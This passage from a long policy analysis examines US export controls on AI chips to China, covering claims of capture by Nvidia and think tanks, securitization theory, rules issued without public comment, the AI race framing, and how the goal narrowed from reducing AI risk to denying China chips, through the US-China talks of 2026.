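Many think tanks depend on government contracts. The Air Force funded RAND's early growth, and Cruz's September letter lists two contracts that the Department of Homeland Security gave RAND in 2021 and 2022, one of them without competition. But those contracts were for research on misinformation, so they are poor evidence of government influence on RAND's chip work. CSET relied on private money and needed agency contracts less than RAND did. Open Philanthropy's grants may therefore have made CSET less dependent on government but more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

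CSET still needed officials to listen to its researchers and hire them. Khan and Flynn wrote about hypersonic weapons and surveillance, which already worried the Pentagon, rather than about AI escaping human control. They may have chosen these reasons to suit their readers or because they believed them. Buchanan said he answered only to the president and senior staff, which is a good defence against the charge that he served a donor. But it also shows how dependent an expert becomes in government, where he can't easily tell the public that a policy has gone too far.

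Evidence that an agency had captured researchers might include a draft from which they removed a recommendation after officials objected, or a contract that ended because of an unwelcome finding. No such evidence has come to light for the chip controls, but it would be hard for outsiders to find because much of the relevant work is secret and researchers can censor themselves without being asked.

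### Nvidia's campaign

Nvidia fits the definition of capture most literally, because it is the company the chip controls regulate. Carpenter and Moss call capture "corrosive" when it works by means other than shutting out competitors. The usual example is an industry that gets its own rules weakened.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appealed directly to Trump, and the company lobbied Congress against the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators dropped from the 2025 defence bill. Nvidia's trade association also opposed mandatory location checks for chips. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could meet such a requirement. If so, lawmakers were hearing a public objection that Nvidia, the most important company affected, did not believe.

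Between July 2025 and January 2026, the government loosened controls on Nvidia's chips while tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. Nobody has found a comparable policy change that followed pressure from Open Philanthropy or Anthropic.

Nvidia's influence on the loosening of export controls in 2025 and 2026 is therefore the best-supported case of capture, but the evidence falls short of proof, and Trump had his own reasons to allow the sales. The harm to the public is also disputed. Nvidia benefits if China keeps depending on American chips, but Biden's Treasury, which had no commercial interest in selling them, argued for the same dependence in 2022.

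If this was capture, it was probably weak, since Nvidia still needs a licence to sell its best chips to China. The Biden administration also imposed the original controls in 2022 over the company's objections.

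## Securitization and its effect on how decisions are made

By treating chips as a matter of national security, officials affected who could take part in decisions about chip controls, whether or not any company or donor had captured the policy. Political scientists call it "securitization" when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts measures it would normally resist. Some critics think this has happened to AI and has made policy more secretive and less able to protect people from AI itself.

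### Speakers, audiences and exceptions

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A securitization needs:

- a speaker, usually someone in authority, who declares a threat;
- a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state;
- an audience whose acceptance the speaker needs;
- an exceptional measure, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that sets aside the usual rules.

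A speech that asks for exceptional measures against a threat is only a "securitizing move". It succeeds if the audience agrees. The theory is about how people come to accept such measures, so it applies whether the threat is real or imaginary.

In 2005 the political scientist Thierry Balzacq objected that this account made security talk look like a formula that works whenever someone in authority says the right words. He thought it was closer to ordinary persuasion, which depends on the circumstances, the speaker's standing and what the audience already fears. A government may also have several audiences, wanting the public's moral support but needing formal permission only from a cabinet or legislature. The formal audience for the October 2022 controls was very small. Biden had to approve them, and did so over the Treasury's objections. Most of the public heard about them only afterwards.

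Securitization differs from militarization, in which the armed forces take a larger part in an activity or people develop a technology for war. Google's work on Project Maven was militarization, but it did not require anyone to suspend a rule. A government that closes its borders during an epidemic may securitize a disease without involving soldiers. Securitization also differs from the ordinary politics of security, in which legislators debate a defence budget, weigh it against schools and hospitals, and vote.

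The chip controls only partly fit the theory. In his September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan called advanced chips "foundational" but did not say that the country's survival depended on them. BIS came closer to that claim in the rule, where it cited a forecast by the US intelligence agencies that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

*The United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, points to a more important change in how the government justifies restrictions. The Trump administration's official reason for restricting Huawei in 2019 was that the company had evaded sanctions on Iran. In 2022 the government restricted China as a whole because of what it might do with a technology. It is much harder to disprove a forecast like this than to dispute an accusation about past conduct.

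### A study of 25 American texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined how American institutions talk about AI, using 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). Each text had to come through an established channel from someone with the authority or influence to shape the debate. For the government texts, they searched departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats.

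They then labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation". Most of the codes came from securitization theory, and they added others after a first reading. Software counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They used the results to distinguish three ways of talking:

- In threat language, an identifiable enemy endangers something's survival, which justifies exceptional measures.
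- In risk language, certain conditions could lead to harm, which justifies precautions and continuing oversight.
- In ordinary political language, AI is one subject among many, and people can trade its benefits against other goods.

The government used both threat and risk language. In Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.3 per cent of the codes researchers assigned and "militarization" 1.6 per cent. In a report by NSCAI, the commission that recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, "regulation" made up 3.3 per cent and "militarization" 10.7 per cent, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. Across all 25 texts they coded, "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

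The scientific organizations mostly described AI as a danger to all of humanity, which the researchers call "macrosecuritization". Exceptions included the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote about the survival of the "free world" and cast China as the main threat.

These counts describe the texts' vocabulary fairly well, but they are weaker evidence of securitization. The researchers searched for documents about security and risk, so "security" was unsurprisingly the most common code. A report by the Congressional Research Service had by far the highest reported share of "militarization", at 43.7 per cent. That service briefs members of Congress and does not campaign for emergency powers, so the code probably reflected the report's subject more than its purpose. The study also did not test whether the texts persuaded any audience,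 which Balzacq would consider essential.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that much of the difference comes from an institution's mandate, since a security commission looks for enemies while a White House office that has to manage many policies looks for risks. They also suggest, more tentatively, that threat language was more common under Trump's first administration and risk language under Biden's. The October 2022 controls count against the second suggestion, because Biden's officials wrote them and named China throughout.

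### Rules without prior comment

A federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and waits at least 30 days after issuing the final version before enforcing it. BIS released the October 2022 rule on 7 October and began enforcing parts of it the same day. It took comments afterwards, with a deadline of 12 December that it later extended to 31 January 2023.

BIS could legally issue the rule without proposing it first. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual rule-making procedure, and the general law on rule-making has a separate exemption for military and foreign affairs. The 2018 act also rules out most ordinary court challenges to how BIS makes its decisions. Because BIS did not have to propose the rule, it did not have to analyse the effect on small businesses either. It did estimate the paperwork, at 1,700 extra licence applications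 a year and about half an hour for each, or some 830 hours in total. The estimate did not include lost sales.

For the chipmaking tools, however, BIS could have used a separate process that the 2018 act created for controlling emerging and foundational technologies, which includes public comment. BIS declined, citing the "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". Appeals to urgency are typical of securitization, and this one is a little hard to accept because the White House had an initial plan almost a year earlier. The better reason for secrecy was BIS's worry that Chinese buyers would stockpile. A government that plans to devalue its currency keeps quiet for much the same reason.

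The defence that advance notice would let buyers stockpile is weaker for the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'* notes that this was also an interim final rule, and Nvidia complained that the document of more than 200 pages was "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". But companies had 120 days to comply, so they could have stockpiled anyway. Officials more likely hurried because Biden had one week left in office.

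Nvidia's complaint about legislative review is less convincing, because Congress had already given the executive branch the power to write such rules. Secrecy kept the company out of the drafting, but it still had time to make its case before the rule took effect, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before the deadline.

The Trump administration used the same procedure in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the remote access rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, with some changes that companies had not expected. Administrations of both parties therefore normally issue export controls without prior comment, which is exceptional in most federal regulation.

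Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote that when a threat persists, a government may build the exception into its institutions, so officials no longer have to argue for it each time. Congress did this for export controls decades ago. Once officials decided to govern AI through chip exports, they could use procedures that would have been very controversial for a rule on, say, chatbot safety. By contrast, when BIS wanted American developers to report large training runs, it published a proposal in September 2024, invited comments, and still had no final rule when Biden left office.

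The government's letters to individual companies were more unusual than its rules. In August 2022 and again in April 2025, officials restricted Nvidia's sales by writing to the company, and the public learned of the restrictions only when Nvidia disclosed them to its investors.

The security label also makes the controls harder to challenge abroad. In December 2022 China brought a case at the World Trade Organization and accused the United States of having "overstretched the notion of national security". The United States has long argued that the organization cannot review a country's judgement about its own security.

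### Who promoted the AI race

Talk of a race with China began before CSET existed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build AGI and OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Facebook, was in trouble over its handling of users' data, told senators that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China.

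Defence contractors used the same argument to sell to the Pentagon. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. NSCAI, led by Eric Schmidt, had given the idea of an AI race with China official backing in 2021. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, this increasingly became a race to build AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for tighter chip controls so that democracies would build powerful AI first.

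Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But people have cited the race with China in support of opposite policies. Anthropic used it to argue for restricting chip sales, while Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, used it to argue for selling more chips so that the world would run on American technology. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and in every proposal, including one on copyright. The race therefore explains why officials listened to these companies and advisers better than it explains what the officials decided.

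The description of China is also doubtful. China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. The Transformer article names CSET and RAND among the organizations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race, though Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded both.

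This rhetoric predated the compute network, whose audience already believed in a race. The network showed that audience where the rival was vulnerable. Balzacq thought the original securitization theory neglected this kind of context.

### New names for the safety institutes

By early 2024, Britain and the United States had each set up an AI safety institute to test advanced models. In February 2025, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

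When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, its work changed less than its name. It had studied weapons and cyberattacks from the start, and after the renaming, in July 2025, it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. People concerned about discrimination lost the most from the change.

The American change was different because the new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But he also told the centre to test whether models could help with weapons and hacking, and to look for hidden dangers in foreign systems. His department was much more willing to use security as a reason to examine Chinese AI than to accept it as a reason to regulate American companies.

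### The case against security language

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments have come to believe they must give up safety rules to win the race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions:

- A country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead.
- Safety rules seriously slow innovation.
- The resulting lead adds more to national security than the missing rules take away.

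He disputes the idea of a lasting lead, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. On innovation, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. On security, he expects deregulation to make it easier for enemies to spread propaganda, for small groups to develop biological weapons, and eventually for companies to release systems nobody can control.

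His point about security is the most persuasive, because a terrorist with a stolen or published model is dangerous whichever country leads. The figures on the gap are weaker evidence because they come from a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Those votes are a poor measure of hacking ability or of how many copies of a model each country can run. The comparison with cars is also only suggestive, since some rules do slow companies down.

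There is some evidence that the race argument has this effect on policy. David Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's executive order by pointing to DeepSeek. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead, and the governor vetoed it in 2024, though he gave other reasons. But the argument has also failed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. California passed a milder safety law a few months later.

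Abiri's theory also has to explain the chip controls, which are regulation and cost Nvidia a great deal. Security language seems to favour rules aimed at foreign targets, even when they cost an American company money, and to make it harder to pass rules aimed at domestic ones.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a different criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power decide whether something is safe by comparing its risk with a level that society has agreed to accept. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop this method. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. He thought experts should calculate the risks but leave elected governments to decide how much risk was acceptable.

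AI has no such agreed level. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have set their own, and have used the supposed race with China to justify putting unreliable systems into military use. They call this "safety revisionism". In their view, AI developers have borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from older fields but dropped the strict standards that went with them. A military that adopted such systems would give its enemies new weaknesses to exploit.

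This criticism is mainly about weapons and critical infrastructure, not chip exports, but it does apply to the compute network in one respect. Specialists chose the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order as a measure of computation, without basing it on a stated level of acceptable harm. But it is hard to set a limit in deaths per year for an event that has never happened, such as losing control of an AI system.

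Starr developed his method during a real arms race with the Soviet Union, and the method survived, so an arms race does not have to lower safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably agree, since they blame the people who use the race as an excuse. But Starr's example means that security language alone does not explain the decline they describe.

### What supporters can say in reply

Some of the threats are real. BIS had listed four of the 28 Chinese organizations singled out by the October 2022 rule because it believed their supercomputers were used for work on nuclear explosives. Securitization theory cannot show that such a belief is wrong, and a government would also be mistaken to ignore it for fear of sounding alarmist.

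Security agencies can also do things that other offices can't. To find out whether a model would help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, testers need to know which details are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. Intelligence agencies can look for smuggled chips abroad.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a country acting for its own security may protect others by accident. If the United States made AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, this would also keep the models from criminals. They suggest that national measures can be a step towards international ones, as when countries gave up biological weapons for their own reasons and then negotiated a treaty. That example is weakened by the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty in 1972 and secretly expanded its programme. Still, they are right that measures against a danger all countries share are more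 likely to help everyone than measures meant to defeat a rival, and the chip controls were mostly of the second kind.

Supporters can also argue that safety language alone had achieved very little. By 2023 Congress had passed no law on reporting AI training, so Biden had to rely on the Defense Production Act, a national defence law. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call such reporting compatible with normal politics, because medicine and aviation have similar rules. That is true in principle, but normal politics had not produced such a rule for AI. Treating AI as a security issue got the government to act, but only through a measure that the next president could cancel alone.

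### When chip controls became a bargaining item

Officials who really regard something as a threat to survival should be unwilling to bargain over it. The events of 2025 are therefore hard to reconcile with the view that the United States had securitized AI chips.

In April the Trump administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. In May, according to CSIS's *London Calling*, the administration responded to China's controls on rare earths by restricting exports of jet engines, ethane and chip design software. Ethane is a gas used to make plastic, so it is hard to see restricting it as protection against a military threat. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* observed that officials seemed neither to intend the measures to last nor to defend them on national security grounds. Lutnick said on television that the United States was "strong enough to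 annoy you back". According to Fortune (2025), he later said the United States would lift the measures once rare earths started to flow.

Officials at first treated AI chips as separate from rare earths. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that there was "no quid pro quo" of chips for rare earths, and cited the restriction on the H20 chip as proof (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A month later, the administration agreed to allow H20 sales again, and Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on rare-earth magnets (Trivium China, *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China*, 2025).

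One can defend the trade on security grounds, because American weapons need rare-earth magnets too. Trump also considered the H20 obsolete, and his administration did not offer China Nvidia's best chips. But the administration then took 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales, which is hard to reconcile with treating the chip as a security threat.

Wæver calls the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining "desecuritization", a term that only partly fits what happened in 2025. Officials stopped treating the H20 as too dangerous to sell, but they kept the power to restrict it by letter and to release it with a private assurance. Desecuritization should also have brought back open debate, but the president instead gained a trade weapon he could use without asking Congress or the public. Balzacq's correction helps explain this, because Biden had accepted the argument about chips and Trump,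 the new audience, apparently had not.

The research firm Rhodium Group asked whether people would remember the H20 decision as a shallow transaction or a lasting change. The bargaining has lasted. *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved* (Profit by Pakistan Today) reported that Chinese negotiators had already appeared in June 2025 to link magnets for military use to American limits on the most advanced AI chips. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that in November 2026 BIS extended its suspension of the rule on companies half owned by listed entities until 10 January 2027. The two countries' tariff truce ends on the same day.

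When the United States issued its remote access rule that month, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the understandings between the two presidents, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). That objection fits a broken trade promise better than a national security measure, and after the H20 deal Beijing had some reason to see the rule as a broken promise.

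## From reducing AI risk to denying China chips

The researchers who first wrote about governing AI through compute mostly wanted to make advanced AI less dangerous, whoever built it, but by 2025 American officials were trading access to AI chips for rare-earth magnets. Goal narrowing happens when an institution acts on one part of a broad aim, such as reducing AI risk, and that part comes to replace the whole.

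A narrowed goal is easy to confuse with compromise, capture or a justified change of mind. Suppose a group of doctors campaigns against air pollution, and the only office that will listen is customs, which bans dirty foreign lorries at the border. If the doctors accept the ban as a first step and keep asking for rules on domestic lorries, they have compromised. If a domestic lorry maker steered the campaign towards its foreign competitors, the campaign has been captured. If the doctors measured the air and found that foreign lorries caused nearly all the pollution, they have changed their minds for a good reason. But if none of this happened, and a few years later everyone measures success by the number of lorries turned back, the goal has narrowed.

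To see what became of the rest of the aim, one can check whether people with influence still ask for it and whether those who stopped can explain why.

### The researchers' aims and the 2022 rule

A 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues gives the fullest list of what compute governance could do. The table compares the aims on that list with the October 2022 controls.

| | What researchers wanted | What the October 2022 controls did |
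|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Officials would know who was training advanced AI, including American companies | Licence applications identified some buyers in China, but nobody had to report a training run |
| Access | Governments would provide computing power to users who could not otherwise afford it | Chinese companies lost access, and nobody gained any |
| Limits | A regulator could stop any reckless developer | China could not buy the best chips, while American developers could train what they liked |
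| Stated purpose | Less risk from advanced AI, whoever built it | Slower Chinese progress in weapons, military planning and surveillance |

This is a little unfair to the officials. Researchers did not publish most of the detailed proposals in the first three rows until after the controls came out, so the White House could not have dropped the plan for a chip register, for example. But the general aims were older, as Hwang's 2018 paper shows.

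The government did not reject the broader aims outright either. Its goal could narrow to denying China chips without anyone deciding that it should. Biden's 2023 order gave officials some visibility into American training runs, but it was an executive order, so Trump could cancel it with a signature, and he did. The export controls lasted because they had a permanent office, a law behind them and support in both parties.

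### Triolo's complaint and Jacobin's

Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on technology policy in China, argued against this change in 2025. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he traced the controls to compute governance and Washington's enthusiasm for chokepoints. He thought the early advocates of compute governance had been right to worry about terrorists and other malicious users. He wrote that in 2021 and 2022 their concern with misuse in general "morphed into a focus on China in particular".

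Triolo argued that this made the world less safe, because global rules for AI cannot work without China's government and companies, and a country under a technology blockade has less reason to help write them. Without talks, each government also has to guess how close the other is to AGI. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were about to reach it with chips from Taiwan, that might prompt them to move against Taiwan. Either country might attack the other's data centres. He added that American officials had hardly considered how AI could benefit people in China, for example in medicine, and that China's leading AI companies had little or no connection with its armed forces.

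Triolo's dates are slightly late, because CSET's papers had singled out China by 2020. His strongest point is about terrorists. He shared the original concern about that danger, and the export controls do very little to address it. His claim that American policy has "blocked" cooperation on safety is harder to accept, given what the two governments did in 2026.

*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, is harsher than Triolo, who saw a reasonable worry that had drifted. It argues that think tanks tied to effective altruism used their easy access to the White House to promote hostility to China, "casting the development of AI as the new arms race". It says the 2022 controls showed every sign of CSET's careful direction, since senior officials from CSET had already written and spoken at length about using export rules to slow Chinese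 AI.

They had written about it, but "directed" overstates their role. Khan and Flynn had advised against an early ban on chips, and the final policy came out of a long dispute among departments, which the president had to settle. Washington was also talking about an AI race before CSET opened. Effective altruists were much less united about China than the magazine implied.

### How effective altruists reacted

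In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, posted a week after the controls came out, poppinfresh (2022) asked Effective Altruism Forum readers whether the policy made a global catastrophe more or less likely. The writer was surprised by how strong the measures were and how little anyone had said about their effects on other dangers that also require cooperation with China, such as pandemics.

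The post reached no conclusion on whether the controls made war more likely. Countries that depend on each other's trade have more to lose by fighting, though the evidence that this keeps the peace is mixed. But some theorists think war is most likely when one great power overtakes another, and the controls might delay that moment.

Commenters disagreed about whether the controls would reduce AI risk. One, aogara, expected them to slow Chinese AI by a few years, which seemed good because China "more or less does not care" about existential risk from AI. But aogara also thought the United States was giving up influence, because if China stopped depending on its chips, it could not later use them to press for safety standards. Another, ofer, asked for evidence that the Chinese government cared less than the American one, and cited principles published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence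 in 2019 that called for research on the risks of superintelligence and for avoiding a "malicious AI race". Aogara conceded that the answer was unclear, but still preferred that OpenAI and DeepMind reach AGI first because both had invested in safety. A third commenter thought the controls would convince China that it was in an arms race.

People who had planned this policy as a way to reduce AI risk could presumably have answered these questions. But most of the commenters were outsiders, and any former colleagues in the White House had good reason not to comment.

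### A policy without an agreed goal

Insiders had no clear answer either. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and was leading it by 2025, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that September that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the export controls. She thought this was partly because hostility to China was one of the few things American politicians still had in common. They could support a policy that would hurt China without settling what it was for or how to tell whether it was working.

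The goal of the controls narrowed because safety researchers, security specialists and politicians backed them for different reasons. The only aim they all shared was for China to have fewer advanced chips, so the government will pursue that aim when circumstances change.

Toner also thought that the original case for controlling chipmaking tools was sound, but that the government had implemented those controls poorly and attention had wrongly shifted to the chips themselves. Her view was close to what CSET had recommended in 2020, so she was partly defending her own institution's work. But several of the officials responsible for the shift were her former colleagues, which makes her criticism more credible.

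### Whether CSET had a broader goal to lose

A defender of the network could argue that its goals never narrowed, because CSET never aimed to reduce the risk of AI escaping human control. CSET had "security" in its name and wrote for national security officials from the start, and Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper made no argument about that risk.

That is a fair reply on CSET's behalf, but people around it had the broader goal. Flynn and Toner had both worked on the 2018 report about malicious uses of AI, which covered misuse by anyone. Open Philanthropy was worried about accidents and arms races when it funded CSET. Even CSET's own *Agile Alliances* included proposals on safety standards alongside the one on chips, but the chip proposal got much further in government.

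The objection does correct the usual story about when the argument narrowed. Much of that seems to have happened in 2019 and 2020, when people worried about AI in general chose to work through security institutions and to give reasons those institutions already accepted. By the time the White House was planning the controls, there was little of the broader argument left for officials to discard.

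### Amodei and the case for a lead

Dario Amodei's change of position looks like another example, though he has given reasons for it. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By late 2024, as the head of Anthropic, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one, by building quickly and denying its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment.

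Under the plan, the coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and offer to share the benefits with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better by accepting the same terms than by competing. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. In January 2025 he added that AI might soon help to build better AI, which could make a temporary lead last.

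The two positions can be reconciled, although Triolo treats them as contradictory. A race is most dangerous when it is close, because neither side dares to stop and test its systems. A large lead gives a country time to do so. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that denying China chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. This is the best safety argument for the controls. Anthropic also benefits when its Chinese competitors lack chips, but Amodei's position seems closer to a change of mind than to goal narrowing, because he still connects the controls to the original danger.

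His argument depends on how large the lead is and on whether anyone uses it to work on safety. In September 2025 Toner put the lead at about nine months, perhaps more. Suppose the leading American company is nine months ahead of its best Chinese rival but only two months ahead of another American company. It can spend two months on safety before the American rival overtakes it. The other seven months are useful only if all the American companies slow down together, which would require a rule or an agreement that the export controls don't provide.

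The lead is also easy to lose. Toner said the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models. Stealing one would wipe out much of the lead at once, though China would still need chips to run it on a large scale.

Supporters can reply that a lead at least makes caution politically possible, because without one, any proposal to slow down would meet the objection that China was about to take over. But Washington used the race as a reason against safety rules even while the United States was ahead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said he opposed strong regulations to control AI: "Frankly, I won't allow that." The controls may have gained some time, but the federal government had no plan to use it for safety.

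### Talks with China, 2022 to 2026

The other two defences are that the controls don't prevent talks and that they give the United States something to bargain with. Whether either holds depends on what happened between the US and Chinese governments.

China suspended several kinds of official talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and two months before the chip controls. In November 2023, Chinese officials attended Britain's summit on AI safety and signed its declaration, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin official talks on AI. The first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Toner, the United States sent some of its best technical experts, while China sent diplomats who specialized in dealing with Americans and knew almost nothing about AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision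 to use nuclear weapons.

Toner attributed the lack of progress mainly to causes other than chips. The two governments disagreed about whether AGI was possible or dangerous. China knew that the United States was usually keener to talk, so it could demand something in return for attending. American diplomats were also sceptical because of a 2015 agreement in which China promised to stop stealing companies' trade secrets. The consensus among American specialists is that China resumed the theft within months.

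Official contact increased in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times before December. On the morning of their Washington meeting in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them.

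By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing called it AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

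The controls and the talks then advanced together. The United States issued its rule on remote access to chips on the day Trump left for Asia, Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Three days later he met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

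Bessent was more specific in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, and that their competition over AI would not affect this.

So Triolo's strongest claim was wrong, because the controls did not rule out talks even in the week that the United States tightened them. The Cold War makes this less surprising, since Washington negotiated missile limits with Moscow while refusing to sell it computers. A weaker version of his argument is still plausible. He had wanted a bilateral dialogue accompanied by looser controls on some chips, and the dialogue came in the year that the United States began to license sales of the H200. Looser controls may have helped, or trade may have mattered more.

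The agreements also had very little substance, but in September it was President Trump who resisted going further. Xi may have been sincere, or he may have seen that a general slowdown would help China because it was behind. Either way, Trump's dislike of regulation limited the outcome more visibly than Chinese anger about chips did.

### Whether the controls gave Washington leverage

There is little evidence that leverage from the chip controls produced the agreements of 2026. The United States did not publicly offer to loosen the controls in exchange for safety measures, and China did not publicly ask it to. Washington had used chips as a bargaining item the year before, but in exchange for magnets.

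Leverage also depends on China still wanting the chips. Bessent said in November that the H200 remained the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been "a paucity of orders" as Chinese companies tried to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, they may need American chips again, but by late 2026 Beijing seemed willing to put up with worse ones. This is roughly what aogara had feared in 2022.

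The arguments about time and leverage also conflict. To use the controls as leverage, the United States has to be willing to sell China better chips in return for something, and that would shorten its lead. Amodei's plan avoids this problem by delaying the bargain until the democracies have such a large advantage that their rivals give up competing. With a gap of months, neither country is near that point. A smaller bargain is possible now, such as Sebastian Mallaby's idea of loosening controls in exchange for joint limits on publishing dangerous models, but its supporters would have to accept a smaller lead.

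### Proposals to halt or pause AI

Some people outside government still want to use compute for the original purpose of reducing AI risk, and go much further than Sastry and colleagues did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to track large concentrations of computing power.

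A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, argued in *Time* that six months was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computation used for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wanted no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and was willing to see countries bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Unlike the officials behind the export controls, Yudkowsky wanted to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests".

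In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted an international agreement that the United States and China would lead together. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require supervision of those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could do little training. The agreement would have allowed GPT-3 but not DeepSeek's V3, whose training used more than three times the limit. It would affect American companies most, because they own most of the chips.

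These proposals rely on the same facts about chips as the export controls. They differ in who has to comply, and they need China's consent, as arms control needed Moscow's. They also had far less political support. American officials had spent four years restricting China's access to chips without limiting training at home. A limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would stop a great deal of useful and probably harmless work, so officials had reasons besides rivalry with China to reject it. The people who wanted to use compute to restrain every developer still held that view, but they had much less access to the offices that write rules.

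### Ball on path dependence

Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, has argued that the chip controls created path dependence, where an early choice makes other choices harder later. If he is right, the government can't easily return to the broader aim, even under a president who wants to.

The limits on chips themselves have not been hard for later governments to change, as the Trump administration's decisions on the H20 and H200 showed.

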